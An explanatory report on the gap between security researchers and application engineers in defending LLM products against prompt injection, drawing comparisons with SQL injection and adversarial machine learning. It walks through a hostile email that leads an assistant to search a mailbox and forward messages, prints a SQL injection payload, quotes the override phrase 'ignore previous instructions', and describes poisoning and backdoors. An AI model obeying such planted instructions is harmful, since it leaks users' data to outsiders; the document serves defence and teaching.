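# The knowledge gap between security researchers and application engineers in building safe LLM products

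## Prompt injection, and who is in a position to defend against it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Text from an untrusted source, such as an email, web page or shared document, enters the model's input and makes the application do something its developer or user did not intend. Security researchers, who mainly find, explain and measure attacks, have studied the problem since 2022. But application engineers write most of the code that determines how much harm an attack can do. They write the prompts, connect the tools, set the permissions and choose what appears on the screen. Many of them understand the attack only roughly. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that even experienced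 web developers do not understand it well.

The name "prompt injection" caught on in September 2022. Riley Goodside had shown on Twitter that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained a command to do something else. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), borrowing it from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. He came to the term independently, but a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had already written of a "prompt-injection attack" that May. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had also reported the weakness to OpenAI in May, as "command injection".

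### One input, several authors

In most LLM applications, the engineer writes standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the user types a request. The application fetches whatever material the request calls for, such as search results or a document, and sends all three to the model as one input.

In 2022, engineers built prompts by joining strings, so the joining was visible in their code. Current interfaces accept the system prompt, the user's messages and tool results under separate labels, but software then turns them back into a single stream of text with markers between the parts, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes. Model companies train their models to give the system prompt priority over the user, and to treat tool results as information rather than as instructions. The models learn this ranking in training and no code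 enforces it, although an engineer could reasonably suppose that the labels work like access rights.

Ye and colleagues measured how weak the habit is. They wrapped identical web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded the text. They then labelled user-style text as tool output. In three of the models they tested, style outweighed the label, and the probe gave a probability of 79% to 88% that the model was registering the text as a user's. They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent (an application in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools) to leak data. The success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most.

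The same thing can happen without an attacker. In June 2024, Willison's series *Prompt injection* described a chatbot that someone had built to answer questions from the documentation for one of his software tools. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The search step had pulled in release notes containing a sample prompt, "Pretend to be a witty gerbil", and the model had followed it.

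David C traces all this to the fact that an LLM only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text so far and has no separate category for instructions. He concludes that the attack may never be eliminated. OpenAI has similarly written that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### A hostile email, step by step

An assistant that reads a user's email, summarises it on request and can send messages can be attacked through indirect prompt injection, in which hostile text arrives in content the model reads. The attacker needs no access to the application, and anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the model by sending an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, listed assistants of this kind among the likely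 targets.

1. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email. Somewhere in it, perhaps in white letters on a white background, is a passage addressed to the assistant, asking it to find certain messages and send them to an outside address.
2. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail.
3. The application calls its mail-reading tool and adds the results, hostile email included, to the input that already holds the system prompt and the user's request.
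4. The model cannot reliably tell whose words are whose. It outputs a request to search the mailbox, and then a request to send what the search found.
5. The application's code carries out both requests with the user's credentials. To the mail server this is a legitimate user sending mail.
6. The user gets a summary, which may mention none of it.

The harm occurs at step 5, in ordinary code that an application engineer wrote or configured. Security specialists have long called a component in this position a "confused deputy", meaning one that holds legitimate powers and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies.

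The attack's success rate varies widely. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's note about a restructuring and states in passing that the assistant has full authorisation to process employee profiles. In testing, it succeeded half the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. In a public contest in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and extract a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Writing about the result that June, Willison credited the model companies' training but still advised against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. His reading seems right, because the contest covered one assistant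 guarding one secret, while a commercial product has to withstand every attacker for as long as it runs.

### Why jailbreaking is a different problem

In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model produce content that the model company trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for napalm. The user is attacking the company's rules, whereas in the email case the user is the victim. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to an indirect injection: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source with no authority to direct either. A user can also carry out a prompt injection directly, for example by telling a translation app to write a pirate poem instead. Even then, the attack overrides the engineer's instructions rather than the model company's rules.

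In March 2024, Willison distinguished prompt injection from jailbreaking, arguing that an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. He added that the harm from a jailbreak is usually an embarrassing screenshot, whereas the harm from an injection depends on what the application can do. A detection product trained on jailbreaks might therefore stop a user who tries to coax out napalm instructions but miss an email asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures. Forwarding sales figures is not forbidden in itself, so whether the request is an attack depends on who made it and where the figures are going.

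The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" still don't have settled meanings, partly because of how the standard references classify them. The security vendor Pillar Security points out that OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both list jailbreaking under prompt injection. The grouping makes some sense, because both attacks work through crafted input. They also overlap in practice, because many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them. Specialists have confused the two as well. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) admitted to misunderstanding how they were related until an exchange with Willison, Goodside and Greshake.

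Developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often dismiss it as irrelevant to them, according to Willison (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, because they think a napalm recipe embarrasses only the model's vendor. This is his impression from years of explaining the subject, and he offers no count. Their reasoning is understandable, since resistance to jailbreaks comes largely from training, which an application engineer cannot change. But applying it to prompt injection leaves a gap in the email assistant's defenses, because the model company does not know which addresses count as outsiders for this user or whether the assistant needs to send mail at all.

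### Where a defence can sit

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading model companies, divides an agent into the model, its guardrails, the tools, and the harness, which is the code that runs the loop of model and tool calls. Applying this division to the email assistant and adding David C's advice on logging gives seven places for a defence.

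| Place | In the email assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Teaching the model to disregard commands that appear in tool results | Model company |
| Input filter | A classifier that scans each email before the model reads it | Application engineer installs it; a model company or security vendor usually builds it |
| Tool permissions | Whether the assistant can send mail, and to whom | Application engineer, within defaults set by the framework author; the user may grant or revoke |
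| Data access | Which folders and messages the assistant can search | Application engineer and user |
| Output display | Whether a summary may contain live links or load outside images | Application engineer |
| Human approval | A confirmation screen before any message leaves | Application engineer builds it; the user answers it |
| Logging | A record of what the model read and which tools it called | Application engineer, often with the framework's help |

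Model training is the only entry an application engineer can influence just by choosing a different model. Framework authors, who write the libraries and harnesses others build on, matter more than their single mention suggests, because an engineer in a hurry may keep the framework's default settings.

The places also differ in the kind of protection they give. Training and filters lower the odds that an attack succeeds. OpenAI warned in a 2026 post that filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Limits on tools and data are deterministic safeguards, meaning rules in ordinary code that give the same result whatever the model outputs. If the assistant has no tool for sending mail, a malicious email cannot make it send any. According to the Forum's brief, an injection with little effect on a narrowly restricted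 agent could cause a data leak in one with broad access to files and stored credentials. Under the principle security engineers call least privilege, a component gets only the access its task needs.

David C gave this advice in August 2023 in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*. He described a hypothetical bank assistant that reads a malicious transaction reference and sends the customer's money to a thief. He told organisations to design their systems so that they could tolerate the worst thing the application had permission to do.

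Restrictions make a product less useful, which helps explain why engineers do not apply them all. An assistant that cannot write to strangers is safer, but whoever proposes that restriction has to justify the missing feature to colleagues and customers. Researchers have since worked out designs that give up less functionality, though someone still has to build them into products.

Some of the work falls to users. According to The Decoder, OpenAI advises them to keep its browsing agent logged out of their accounts where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad commands, such as to review their emails and do whatever is needed. Willison called it unfair to ask almost any user to make security decisions, and the Forum concedes in its brief that people may click through approval screens without reading them. Users can also create the danger themselves when they combine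 tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into LLM applications. Willison warns against any combination that has what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The email assistant has all three before users add any tools.

Published accounts differ on who is responsible. The Forum's brief first describes "developers" as those who build an agent or its underlying system, and a few lines later as those responsible for the underlying models. The table then assigns most of the controls to "deployers", a term that application engineers may not realise applies to them. CoSAI (2026), a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, gives application developers a separate role from platform and framework providers. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility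 Model for AI* (2026) says it is unclear who must fix flaws in AI systems, and compares this to the confusion in the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers agreed on a division of duties.

One company can also hold both roles. OpenAI makes both the model and the ChatGPT application, and has added a check that looks for information from a conversation being sent to a third party, then blocks the transfer or asks the user. Microsoft (2025) describes a similar set of defenses for its own products, from marking untrusted input to deterministically blocking known ways of leaking data. Engineers who build on someone else's model get fewer of these defenses ready-made. OpenAI recommends that they ask what controls a human employee would have in the same position, and build those. This advice is sensible, but an engineer who has never heard of prompt injection has little reason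 to ask that question.

### Two lines of work

Some of the people who study prompt injection work for institutions or companies, and others work alone. Six researchers at Saarland University, the CISPA research centre and the security firm sequire technology wrote the Greshake paper. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, published a report a day on flaws in AI tools through August 2025, Willison noted. These researchers are trained in computer security, machine learning or both, and they tend to be rewarded for finding flaws, whether with a conference paper, a contest prize, a reputation, or a bounty from the company whose product they broke. Bounties are uncertain. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a web page could lead Claude to give away a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw but paid him nothing, saying its own staff had already found it.

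Application engineers usually come from web or general software development, and their employers pay them to ship features that work. Security is one requirement among many, and it is hard to see in a demonstration. David C reports that many, but not all, courses on building AI systems now include a module on prompt injection. Application engineers and security researchers also tend to judge success differently. A summariser that handles 99 emails in 100 correctly may be a good product, but Willison holds that a defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 has failed, because attackers will look for the one that works. In 2023 he described telling developers that what they wanted to build was unsafe and that they should stop, a role he disliked.

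This picture of the two groups is based more on individual careers and the nature of the jobs than on any survey of training or pay, and it has obvious exceptions. Willison, for example, told RedMonk, an analyst firm, that he had helped create Django, a widely used framework for building web applications. The claim that researchers rarely build products therefore needs testing against the cases that follow. Willison's history also suggests that knowledge may not be enough. Four days after proposing the name "prompt injection", Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote as a "security-minded engineer" who knew how to beat SQL injection and wanted to be sure of his defences before shipping anything, but who had no defence against prompt injection that he trusted.

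## How SQL injection was brought under control, and why the comparison misleads

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In SQL injection, as in prompt injection, a program joins its own instructions to text from an untrusted source. David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous, and that people with long experience of web security are prone to do it. Engineers have had a reliable fix for SQL injection for more than twenty years, so it is natural to look for a similar fix for prompt injection.

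### The attack and the fix

A staff directory might look up a phone number with this query:

```
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = 'Ada'
```

The quotation marks show the database where the name starts and ends. Suppose the engineer's code builds the query by pasting whatever a visitor types between those marks. A visitor who types `O'Brien` gets an error, because the database takes the apostrophe for the end of the name and cannot make sense of the letters after it. If the visitor types `' OR 'a'='a`, the query becomes:

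```
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = '' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since "a" always equals "a", the condition is true for every row, so the database returns the whole directory. This does little harm when the directory is a public phone list, but the same trick works on a table of customers or passwords.

A parameterised query prevents this by putting a placeholder where the visitor's text would have gone:

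```
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?
```

1. The program sends the database this text, all of which the engineer wrote.
2. The database works out the structure of the query: one table, one comparison and one empty slot for a value.
3. The program sends the visitor's text separately, as the value for the slot.
4. The database looks for an employee whose name is literally `' OR 'a'='a`, finds none and returns nothing.

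By step 3 the database has already fixed what the query does, so nothing the visitor types can change it. The protection covers only values. A placeholder cannot stand for a table name, for example, so an engineer who lets visitors choose a table has to check their choice against a list of allowed tables.

### From a hacker magazine to web frameworks

One of the first public descriptions of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998, in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* by rain.forest.puppy, whom eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) identifies as Jeff Forristal. He showed that a visitor to a website could add a second command to a query, and that Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 would run both. A colleague had reported this to Microsoft and, by Forristal's account, the company replied that it was not a problem.

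The article already described the basic fix. Forristal advised readers to keep raw SQL out of their web applications and to pass visitors' input as parameters to procedures stored on the database server. He also showed why cleaning up the input was less dependable. One Microsoft tool doubled every apostrophe, which kept a name like O'Brien intact, but he got around it by attacking a numeric field, where the query had no quotation marks to break out of.

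The fix did not come into general use as soon as it was published. In *How I hacked PacketStorm* (2000), Forristal described breaking into a website for security specialists through its forum software. The following year, Litchfield, in *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, blamed the many vulnerable sites on developers' poor understanding, "or even a complete ignorance of this problem". Microsoft staff explained placeholders in a 2002 book on secure coding, and the company's development rules later required them. MySQL, a widely used free database, added them in a test release in 2004. Automated attacks later compromised a reported half a million or more websites in one year, according to the Pwnie Awards, an annual prize for security research and failures.

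Web frameworks took some of the work away from engineers by generating the SQL for them. But many frameworks also let engineers write their own, and the safe and unsafe forms can look almost the same. The Clean Code Blog (2017) gave these examples from Rails, a framework for the Ruby language:

```
User.where("email = '#{email}'")    # unsafe
User.where("email = ?", email)      # safe
```

David C says that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, that a decade of leaks prompted better defaults, and that the flaw is now rare in websites. But CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and the FBI called it "still a prevalent class of vulnerability" in their alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). They issued the alert after criminals used SQL injection in 2023 to attack MOVEit, a file-transfer product. That campaign affected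 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to a count by the security firm Emsisoft reported in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

The two accounts are compatible, since David C was writing about websites and the American agencies were writing about commercial software. Together they suggest that the fix worked where a framework applied it for the engineer, and that elsewhere the flaw could survive for decades after the industry knew how to remove it.

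### Knowing the fix and using it

A programming contest provides some of the best evidence against the view, suggested by Litchfield's complaint, that developers mainly needed to learn about the attack. Nine professional teams each had 30 hours to build the same small web application. The instructions did not mention security, but the programmers all knew about it from their jobs. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner reported 91 flaws in the nine applications. In 30 cases, a protection that would have prevented the flaw was used correctly elsewhere in the same application, so the team knew the defence but forgot to apply it consistently.

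Protection built into the framework worked better. All seven teams whose frameworks could manage login sessions securely had secure sessions, and the two teams without that support did not. But the study is small, and Finifter and Wagner call even their strongest results no more than suggestive. It also found only four SQL injection flaws, so the evidence for built-in protection comes mostly from other kinds of flaw.

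Figures on SQL injection itself show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Dark Reading's *security tradeoffs in web app development platforms* reported that nearly 40% of websites built with ColdFusion had SQL injection flaws, compared with 14% and 15% for two Java technologies, Struts and JSP. The platform may explain part of the difference, but so may the age of the sites or the skill of their developers.

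Google went further than most frameworks. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), written by a Google security engineer, describes how the company replaced the ordinary database command with one that accepts only a special type of text, `TrustedSqlString`. Engineers can assemble this type only from text fixed in the program's source code. If they try to paste in a visitor's input, the program does not compile, so they have to supply the input through a placeholder. Only a team of experts can grant exceptions.

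An engineer at Google can therefore write safe queries without having heard of SQL injection. Kern reports that this approach has nearly eliminated the flaw there, and he judges that educating developers and hunting for bugs had not been enough. In lecture slides, *Software Security @Scale* (2024), he put the ratio at about one security engineer to hundreds of developers, which helps explain why the company could not rely on experts to check every query. This is Google's own account, and few companies have as much control over how their engineers write code, but it is still strong evidence that safe defaults can prevent flaws that training does not.

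Knowledge still mattered, but fewer people needed it. A few library authors had to understand the attack in detail to design `TrustedSqlString`, and somebody with authority had to make its use compulsory. After that, thousands of application engineers could work without knowing the details of the attack.

### Do simpler interfaces produce secure code?

If defaults matter this much, the obvious next step is to give engineers tools that make security decisions for them. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues tested this idea on encryption, another field in which specialists design protections that other engineers have to use. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands a software library offers programmers.

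The researchers emailed more than 50,000 people who had contributed Python code to GitHub and asked for unpaid volunteers. They randomly assigned each volunteer one of five encryption libraries and gave them short tasks, such as creating a key, storing it safely and encrypting a message. The makers of three libraries (cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl) had aimed to make them easy to use, largely by limiting the programmer's technical choices. PyCrypto and M2Crypto left more of those choices to the programmer. The main analysis covers the 256 people who finished, about three-quarters of whom had no background in security.

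On tasks that used a single shared key, the odds that a working solution was also secure were 11 to 25 times as high with the three simplified libraries as with PyCrypto. Experience with Python made no detectable difference. People with a security background seemed to do somewhat better, but the effect was not statistically significant.

But simplicity alone was not enough. Keyczar had the best security record, but its documentation was so poor that participants produced only 23 working solutions with it, 18 of them secure. PyNaCl had no function for turning a password into an encryption key, and 17 solutions contained an insecure home-made substitute. The hardest task was checking a digital certificate, which proves a server's identity. Only 22% of those who faced it got their code to work, and none of that code was secure. Across all the libraries, about a fifth of working solutions were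 insecure even though the participants who wrote them believed they were safe.

The simplified libraries therefore protected participants only in tasks that their features covered. For other tasks, participants had to improvise, and often did not notice their mistakes. The same could easily happen with an agent framework that restricts its built-in tools but leaves engineers to connect their own.

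The participants also had an advantage that many application engineers lack. They knew they were writing encryption code, and their instructions described users whose devices hostile people might seize. An engineer who connects a mailbox to a language model may not realise there is a security decision to make.

### Why a language model has no placeholder

Conversations with other security professionals partly prompted David C's December 2025 essay. He noticed that many who knew web security assumed prompt injection was conceptually similar to SQL injection. This is one well-placed person's impression, and he gives no figures.

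Prompt injection resembles SQL injection up to a point. In David C's example, a recruiter's app asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the application. As in the staff directory, text that should have been data acts as an instruction. But the parameterised query works because a database treats instructions and values differently, and the placeholder keeps them apart. A language model does not make that distinction, so a placeholder cannot enforce it.

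Developers can imitate a placeholder by putting outside text between special tags, which David C recommends to make attacks harder. But the tags are more text for the model to interpret, and Ye and colleagues' experiments show that such marks may have little effect.

Another difference would remain even if models respected labels much better. A database can store or compare a name without understanding it, so it works just as well when it treats the name as inert. The recruiter's application is useful only if the model understands the CV and adjusts its score accordingly. "I have ten years' experience" is information, and "approve this CV" is an instruction, but "any fair reviewer would approve this CV" is somewhere in between. No placeholder could separate information from instructions here, because the application needs the text to influence the result.

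Expertise in SQL injection can mislead. Someone trained on it knows to find where data and instructions mix and separate them there. When they see an interface with separate fields for the system prompt and the user's message, the fields look like the separation they were taught to build. They may also expect to fix the flaw, test the fix and close the report, while an engineer with no security training might make neither assumption.

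Older, weaker habits from web security also cause trouble. David C warns against blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" because an attacker can reword the command in endless ways. Forristal showed in 1998 that even apostrophes were hard to clean up reliably, and there are far more ways around a rule in English than in SQL.

David C's argument is convincing for current models, but he does not call a complete fix impossible, and nothing he describes rules out a future model that separates instructions from data. His argument also concerns the model rather than the whole application. An engineer can write code that fixes the recipient of a message and lets the model supply only the wording, which is similar to a parameterised query. David C cites research on similar designs, including CaMeL, from Google and ETH Zurich. Such a design can guarantee where a message goes, but an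 attacker may still influence its wording.

### The confused deputy

David C proposes using an older idea in place of the comparison with SQL injection. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the records.

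The compiler had the right to change that file, although the customer did not. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, and no way to show which it was using for a particular request. The email assistant is in the same position when it uses the user's permission to search a mailbox because a stranger told it to in a message.

Tymshare's first repair was a command that let a program specify whose authority it was using. Hardy preferred capabilities, a kind of key that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a key to their output file, but could not give it a key to the billing records because they did not have one.

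The first repair depends on the compiler's author knowing which line of code writes the statistics and which writes the customer's notes. A language model has no such lines, which makes it "inherently confusable". David C therefore says the aim should be to limit what a confused model can do.

Capabilities are more promising because they do not depend on the model correctly interpreting its own position. If the application lets the assistant read only the messages the user has selected, and write only a draft that only the user can send, an attacker can do much less with a hostile email, though the email could still distort the summary. The deputy comparison is therefore a better guide to useful controls than the SQL comparison, which encourages a search for a control that does not exist.

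### What carries over from SQL injection

Limiting privileges was good advice against SQL injection from the start. Forristal's sample code logged in to the database as "sa", the administrator account, so an injected command could do anything the administrator could. He pointed out that SQL Server had a built-in procedure for emailing query results to any address, and advised engineers to block access to such procedures. An application that could read everything and send it anywhere was dangerous in 1998 for much the same reason an email assistant is now.

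For LLM applications, David C passes on a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that had just read a stranger's email could not search the mailbox or forward a file, because the stranger isn't allowed to. Nobody has to judge whether the email is malicious. But the rule would also stop the assistant from finding an old invoice that a genuine customer had asked about, which is the sort of task people buy such assistants for.

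Defaults carry over as well. A framework could refuse by default to give one agent both a tool that reads outside email and a tool that sends messages, and require a specialist to approve exceptions, as Google does with unsafe queries. Setting such defaults is somewhat urgent. David C fears that companies will build generative AI into most of their applications before they design for prompt injection, as they once did with databases and SQL injection. The NCSC has warned that the resulting breaches could exceed those of the 2010s, according to ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches*.

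But such a default would be harder to keep in place than a parameterised query. Almost no website needs its visitors to write SQL, so Google could forbid it and lose very little. Many useful agents need to read messages from strangers and act on them. Their engineers will ask for exceptions, and whoever decides on those requests has to understand what an attacker could do with each exception.

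## Machine-learning security before chatbots: what researchers studied and what companies needed

By 2022, when prompt injection got its name, researchers had been studying attacks on machine-learning models for nearly twenty years, in a field called adversarial machine learning. A spam filter can illustrate the main kinds of attack. A spammer can reword a message until the filter lets it through. Researchers call this evasion, and the reworded message is an adversarial example. A spammer can also poison the filter's training data by getting mislabelled messages into it. A competitor can steal the model by sending it thousands of messages, recording how it classifies them and training a copy on the results. Since 2013, much of the research has been about evading neural networks that classify images. An attacker who knows a network's internals can compute its gradient, which shows how a small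 change to each pixel would shift the network's output, and then change the pixels that affect the output most. The altered picture may look the same to a person.

Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, put the research output at more than 2,300 papers in six years. Interviews from the same period suggest that little of this work reached the people who built and ran models in companies.

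### Interviews at 28 organisations

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all from Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who in some organisations were the same person. Ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity and another dozen in sensitive fields such as healthcare, banking and government, so the participants probably knew more about attacks than people at the average company.

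Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about defences, three secured their models, and 22 said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. Six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Each organisation also picked the attack that would hurt it most.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Organisations that picked it |
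|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by querying it | 6 |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from the model's answers | 4 |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden trigger that produces an answer of the attacker's choice | 4 |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial example | Alters an input so that the model misreads it | 2 |

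The published counts add up to 29, one too many, but the ranking is clear. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first partly because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post offensive messages. A financial technology company told them it worried that a similar attack could affect which products it recommended to customers.

Many of the security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against attack, because they expected large companies like Google and Facebook to test whatever they released. Ten organisations rented machine learning as a cloud service, and one interviewee expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". But most of the libraries came with no guidance on securing algorithms against attack. TensorFlow had some security guidance, which mainly covered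 conventional software attacks and linked to tools for testing models. An engineer who treats the labels in a chat interface as access rights is making a similar assumption about a supplier.

The sample left out startups, and most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe. Later studies filled part of that gap.

### Where practitioners expected an attack to come from

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 15 people at small European companies, who drew the systems they worked on and marked where an attacker might strike. Nine of the 14 who described their background had a doctorate, and 12 had taken courses in machine learning. Yet they often moved from attacks on models to ordinary computer security without noticing. One participant started to reason about evasion and ended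 up discussing which keys the company used. Another took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a Python library, whereas the interviewers meant a trigger hidden in the model.

In both cases the participant was imagining a break-in. But an attacker can often evade a model just by sending it an input, as any customer can, and passwords and encryption do not help much against that.

Participants also thought differently about ordinary security threats and attacks on the model. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned an ordinary defence, such as encryption. Eight mentioned a practice that would make attacks on the model harder, such as retraining it, though often they had adopted the practice for another reason, such as improving accuracy. Four said that attacks on the model were someone else's responsibility, for example the client's or a "concern of the other teams". Seven doubted that anyone would have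 the motive or the ability to attack the model.

Franziska Boenisch and colleagues published a survey of practitioners in 2021. Almost two thirds rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks on the researchers' list, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025).

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of why companies had so few defences. The researchers recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and did not mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting people already interested in it. Nearly half the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

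Some of those who did know about it misunderstood how it worked. One participant believed that an attacker would have to get deep into their company's servers to use adversarial examples, but the company let customers query its models over the internet, and that access was probably enough.

When the interviewers asked who should protect the models, one participant answered, "It's not my problem, actually", and assigned the job to a security programmer. Others named the IT department, web developers or the owner of the company. Participants often didn't know the security staff. A manager at a bank said the two teams lived in "two different sets of worlds" and had never worked on a project together.

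Besides lacking knowledge, participants had tight deadlines, and some would not accept a defence that made a model less accurate, since in banking a less accurate model loses money. Those who wanted to learn more mostly had to rely on research papers. One participant, who worked on defence intelligence and read such papers often, guessed that one practitioner in ten could follow them. The three who had encountered the subject at university could each describe a threat but not a specific defence. Nobody in the study knew of any free testing tools, though some existed. Several participants wanted defences built into the libraries they already used, which is roughly how web frameworks reduced SQL injection.

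All these studies rely on self-reports, and the interview samples are too small to give reliable percentages for the industry. Still, the researchers recruited in quite different ways and kept hearing the same things. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed a larger group of 139 practitioners. They found that people's knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how they saw the threat, while the number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had faced threats or expected to become a target. This suggests that teaching engineers about an attack may change their opinion of it without changing their code, at least until their employer expects to be attacked.

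### Isolated models and working systems

A typical laboratory experiment uses a trained image classifier and a set of test images. The attacker may alter each image, but only up to a small limit set in advance. The model's "robust accuracy" is the share of altered images it still classifies correctly. This measure makes defences easy to compare, but it covers only a single model and one narrow kind of tampering.

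In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), from Microsoft and the University of Washington, argued that this was the wrong way to secure a product. They had been given full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users and had attacked them. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. For instance, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next model received data it was never meant to handle and behaved unpredictably.

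Their attacks also seldom worked the first time, even though they knew every component. A system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs could therefore protect a model that is easy to fool. They wanted researchers to treat machine-learning security as part of systems security, a field with long experience of building secure systems that include insecure parts. David C reasons similarly when he advises limiting what a confused model can do. The paper describes experience rather than a controlled study, but few outside researchers have had that kind of access.

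*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's spam defences, which show how different a working system can be from a laboratory model. A spammer who wants to post a forbidden image has to get past four layers of defence.

1. The first looks for automated activity, such as a script that posts repeatedly.
2. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
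3. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting much faster than ordinary users do.
4. The fourth examines the content, and this is where the image classifiers that researchers like to attack do most of their work.

A spammer who gets blocked usually cannot tell which layer blocked the post, and the same post may get a different response the next time. Many published attacks depend on sending a classifier a long series of slightly different images and learning from each response. Facebook's first layer is meant to stop such a series before it reaches the classifier.

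Apruzzese and colleagues then measured how far research had moved away from systems of this kind. They found 88 papers on machine-learning attacks or defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Just 20% included experiments on a real machine-learning system. Evasion featured in 52%, although only two of the organisations in Siva Kumar and colleagues' study had named adversarial examples as their main worry. Six of the 15 practitioners who spoke to Bieringer and colleagues described several models or pipelines working together.

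Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each of the 88 papers is sound on its own, and they praise some for studying more than the model itself. In one, the attackers exploited the step that shrinks an image before it reaches the model. The model correctly identified the shrunken image, but a person looking at the original would have seen a different picture.

The gap was not simply between universities and companies either, because large technology companies employed people who understood both the research and the needs of industry. Employees of Meta, the antivirus company Norton and the security startup Robust Intelligence helped write *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Most of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed did not work with anyone who had both kinds of knowledge.

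### Incentives and access

One explanation for the mismatch is how researchers advance their careers. Conferences accept papers that report something new. A new attack or a higher score on a familiar test can qualify, but keeping a defence working through three years of library updates usually does not. A young academic who needs publications to get a job has good reason to leave that maintenance to others, and a company with a deadline may not do it either.

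This argument is plausible given how academic publishing works, but it is informed opinion, because the count of 88 papers doesn't show why researchers chose to publish what they did.

There is better evidence about the research this system produced. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, observed that researchers reported each new gradient-based attack as beating earlier ones, but tested under different conditions, which made the results too optimistic. Defences often did not last. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and got around seven of them. An engineer who had carefully built one of those seven into a product would have gained little protection from it.

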